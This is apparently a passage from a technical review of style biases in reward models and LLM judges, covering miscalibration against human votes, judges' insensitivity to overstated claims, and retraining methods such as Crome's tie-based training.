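| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | About 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | At least 26% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly lower than people's | About 50% | 40.6% |

Average miscalibration was 39.4%. The preference for structure is the strongest of the five in the table, but it is also the one humans most clearly share. Without the human votes, it would have looked like the worst bias.

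The result for jargon is worse than the skews suggest. An evaluator that chose the jargon-heavy answer at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with people about 48% of the time. The reward models had miscalibration above 50%, so they were no better than this random evaluator at predicting when people would accept jargon.

The LLM judges instead overvalued sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models did not choose it more often than people did, so a finding about one kind of evaluator may not apply to the other.

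### What a target of 50% assumes

Some researchers measure bias against indifference, meaning a 50% preference rate, instead of against human votes. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), an ordinary reward model preferred answers with bold text 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time. The paper's training method brings both rates close to an "ideal" 50%.

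A reward model should ignore formatting only if people are indifferent to it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2025) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favor lists, bold text, links and emoji. A reward model that ignored these features would then not match its users' preferences.

We can't determine the right target from another study's human votes either. People chose Markdown 57% of the time in Soumik's pairs but preferred the structured answer far more often in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. The studies used different questions, rewrites and raters, and any of these could explain the difference.

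### Style or substance in the five features

Style doesn't necessarily explain a gap between evaluators and people, because most of these pairs also differ in content. For instance, the longer answer about exercise contained new facts and an extra "may".

The instructions used to vary vagueness also change the content. GPT-4o writes the vague answer under instructions to touch on a wider range of topics without much detail, and the specific answer under instructions to explain the most relevant topic in depth. An evaluator that picks the vague answer may therefore be rewarding breadth. People may have good reason to prefer the specific answer, but in that case the evaluator is misjudging quality rather than reacting to style.

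The sycophancy prompt suggests validating the user's perspective. For a question like "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", this could change the answer's position as well as its tone. An LLM judge might prefer the result for its friendliness or because it agrees with the opinion.

Structure is the easiest feature for a rewriter to change without changing the content. But the study's appendix has the flattery-removal prompt where the structure-removal prompt should be. This is probably a copying error, since evaluators would be unlikely to favor one version so consistently if both had the same layout.

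### Small samples and majority votes

After Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and split votes, 85 to 98 pairs remained for each feature. For length, people's skew of 33.7% is 30 of 89 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference between people's skew and the reward models' 60.1% is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences could be.

The votes were also often close. The reported agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on this share of the pairs:

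| Feature | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | 57% |
| Structure | 42% |
| Jargon | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 22% |
| Length | 16% |
| Coin tosses, for comparison | 25% |

When the human label is nearly random, every evaluator will have high miscalibration. The 40.6% for sycophancy may therefore reflect disagreement among people more than the behavior of the reward models. The high agreement on vagueness is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the three voters had designed the study and regarded vagueness as a flaw.

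A majority vote can also make a mild preference look strong. Suppose every person has a 39% chance of preferring the longer answer in any pair. A majority of three will choose it in about 34% of pairs, and a majority of 101 in only about 1%. A judge that chose the longer answer 39% of the time would match individual readers but look biased toward longer answers when compared with the larger panel. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the judge's rate with the share of individual votes for the longer answer instead of with the majority's choices.

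Even a reliable human preference may not be a good target. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on an ongoing study in which people talk to two anonymous models and compare them, analyzed 49,383 votes from the UK and US. An LLM scored the conversations for features such as sycophancy and how well the answer achieved the user's goal. The table shows the odds ratio for each feature, which is the factor by which the odds of winning change when a model's advantage on that feature rises by one standard deviation:

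| Feature | All votes pooled | Adjusted for the strength of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

If two answers would otherwise have equal chances, an odds ratio of 1.12 gives the more sycophantic one a 52.8% chance of winning. The pooled odds ratio of 1.33 would give it 57.1%, but that figure is higher mostly because of differences between models. People therefore seem to reward flattery slightly, but they don't reward length.

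A judge whose slight preference for flattery matches people's would not be biased by Soumik's definition. A developer may still want to remove that preference, because training can amplify it. Human votes can show whether people share the judge's preference, but not whether a model should satisfy it.

### Why passing style tests is not enough

An evaluator can ignore style completely and still judge content poorly. In the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, the seven LLM judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after style edits but changed only 31.9% when an edit made a claim go beyond its evidence.

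The 94.5% figure depends partly on the cutoff that turned each judge's graded score into a verdict. With a more responsive cutoff, a judge detects more changes in a claim but also reacts to more harmless edits, so Chen and colleagues held every judge to the same minimum invariance to such edits. They found that the judges had little sensitivity to changed claims at that level.

The edits to the claims fall into two groups. A scope edit makes a claim cover more cases, as when "in this basin" becomes "in all basins". A strength edit makes a claim more forceful without extending it to new cases, as when "may improve" becomes "improves".

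| Edit | Group | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" becomes "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Claim extends to a related field | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation becomes a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Claim covers a wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| A condition disappears | Strength | 37.9% |
| A word such as "substantially" appears | Strength | 23.5% |
| A hedge disappears | Strength | 21.0% |
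| Clauses change order | Style | 8.4% |
| Wording becomes more formal | Style | 5.3% |
| Formatting changes | Style | 2.9% |

On average, the judges changed their verdict on 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven changed it more often for scope edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. The two groups also overlap, since the judges noticed a missing condition more often than they noticed a widened population. Chen and colleagues found that a different grouping of the edits, devised afterwards, explained the results at least as well. The low rate for missing hedges is therefore better supported than the distinction between scope and strength.

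Chen and colleagues also write in their abstract that asking for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but they had not yet measured this.

Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2. Sensitivity ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which still missed 44% of the changes. Given this range, larger models may do considerably better.

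Rewriters often remove hedges, as Belem and colleagues showed, so these judges' insensitivity to hedges matters for style-controlled pairs. A researcher who used one of these judges to check rewrites could miss many of the removals.

Whether an edit counts as style also depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. More formal wording should affect a verdict on tone but not one on accuracy. An invariance test therefore needs a stated criterion, because "which answer is better?" is too broad to determine which edits a judge should ignore.

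### Retraining on biased rewrites

Developers can also use style-controlled pairs to train reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for each of their five features:

1. Find ordinary preference pairs in which neither answer has the feature.
2. Have GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer.
3. Train the reward model to score the original chosen answer above the new rejected one.

They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, and for structure and jargon they added 250 ordinary examples. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. These are the changes in percentage points:

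| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The reward models clearly improved only on vagueness and jargon. They had already matched people on structure, so training them to prefer it less moved them away from people's preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. Checking the human votes first could have prevented it by showing that structure needed no correction.

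The training pairs have a further weakness. The chosen answer is an original and the rejected one is always a rewrite, so any pattern the rewriter introduces appears only in the rejected answers. The test pairs avoid this problem because both answers are GPT-4o rewrites.

A simple reward model shows what this could teach. Suppose it multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight and adds the results. One training step changes the weights by:

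η(1 − p)(features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer)

Here η is the step size and p is the probability that the model currently gives to the chosen answer. Suppose the rewriter was supposed to add only a list, but it also added two facts and corrected two typos:

| Feature | Chosen original | Rejected rewrite | Difference | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0 | 1 | −1 | Falls |
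| Facts | 5 | 7 | −2 | Falls |
| Typos | 2 | 0 | +2 | Rises |

The model learns to give lower scores to answers with lists, but also to answers with facts, and higher scores to answers with typos. Ordinary pairs in the training data would counteract this, but Bharadwaj and colleagues added none for length, vagueness or sycophancy. The stable RewardBench scores suggest that the training did no great damage overall, but they can't rule out a smaller effect, such as a penalty for GPT-4o's phrasing.

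The same GPT-4o prompts produced the amplified answers for training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from the judge recognizing how GPT-4o responds to those prompts. Testing with another rewriter, or with vague and jargon-heavy answers written by people, would show how far the improvement generalizes.

*RewardExplainer* uses similar training pairs but keeps a pair only if the rewrite contains the intended bias and the chosen answer is still substantively better. This filter should remove pairs in which the rewriter improved the rejected answer so much that the label became wrong. In the example above, the chosen answer could still be better overall despite having fewer facts, so the pair could pass the filter and a model trained on it could learn the same wrong lessons.

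### Crome's unrelated questions

Crome, the training method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, mostly avoids having to specify which features are style. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then improves a weak answer or worsens a good one on just one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

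Crome's rewrites also change more than intended. One question asks for two causes of global warming, and the version rewritten to improve accuracy also adds explanations of how those causes work. But Crome has an advantage over the previous method because the rewrite is sometimes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one. If the rewriter makes the same change in both cases, such as correcting typos, the effects will partly cancel.

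Crome also trains on ties. The loss for a tie between answers with scores r₁ and r₂ is:

−½[log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

The loss on a pair labelled as a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training reduces the effect of whatever distinguishes the answers. An answer and its paraphrase are an obvious choice for such a pair, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* warns that paraphrasing may also change the content. If a paraphrase turns "may" into "will", a tie label trains the reward model to ignore the difference in certainty. The model could then do better on style tests while becoming less sensitive to changes in certainty, which judges already tend to miss.

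Crome's main solution is to pair two answers with an unrelated question. In one example, both answers discuss the themes of a Renaissance comedy, but the question is about two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither answer helps with that question, so the tie label is correct even if the answers differ in content.

With one version of Gemma 2 9B, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method for making reward models more robust. The largest gain over RRM was 12.4 points, in safety. Crome's average was higher than RRM's in all six combinations of base model and reward model type, but its accuracy on ordinary chat was lower in five of them, by up to 2.2 points.

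Training with any of the kinds of ties the researchers tried, including paraphrases, worked better than training without ties. Unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. Some confounded ties may therefore help more than they hurt, at least on a benchmark that doesn't specifically test for small changes in certainty.

Training on answers paired with unrelated questions may not remove every style preference. If a reward model favors lists only in answers that fit the question, it will already give two irrelevant answers similar scores, so training it to treat them as tied will change little. A test on relevant answers suggests that the benefit only partly carries over to them. When the researchers applied paraphrases, added comments and other changes meant to preserve meaning to RewardBench, Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM.
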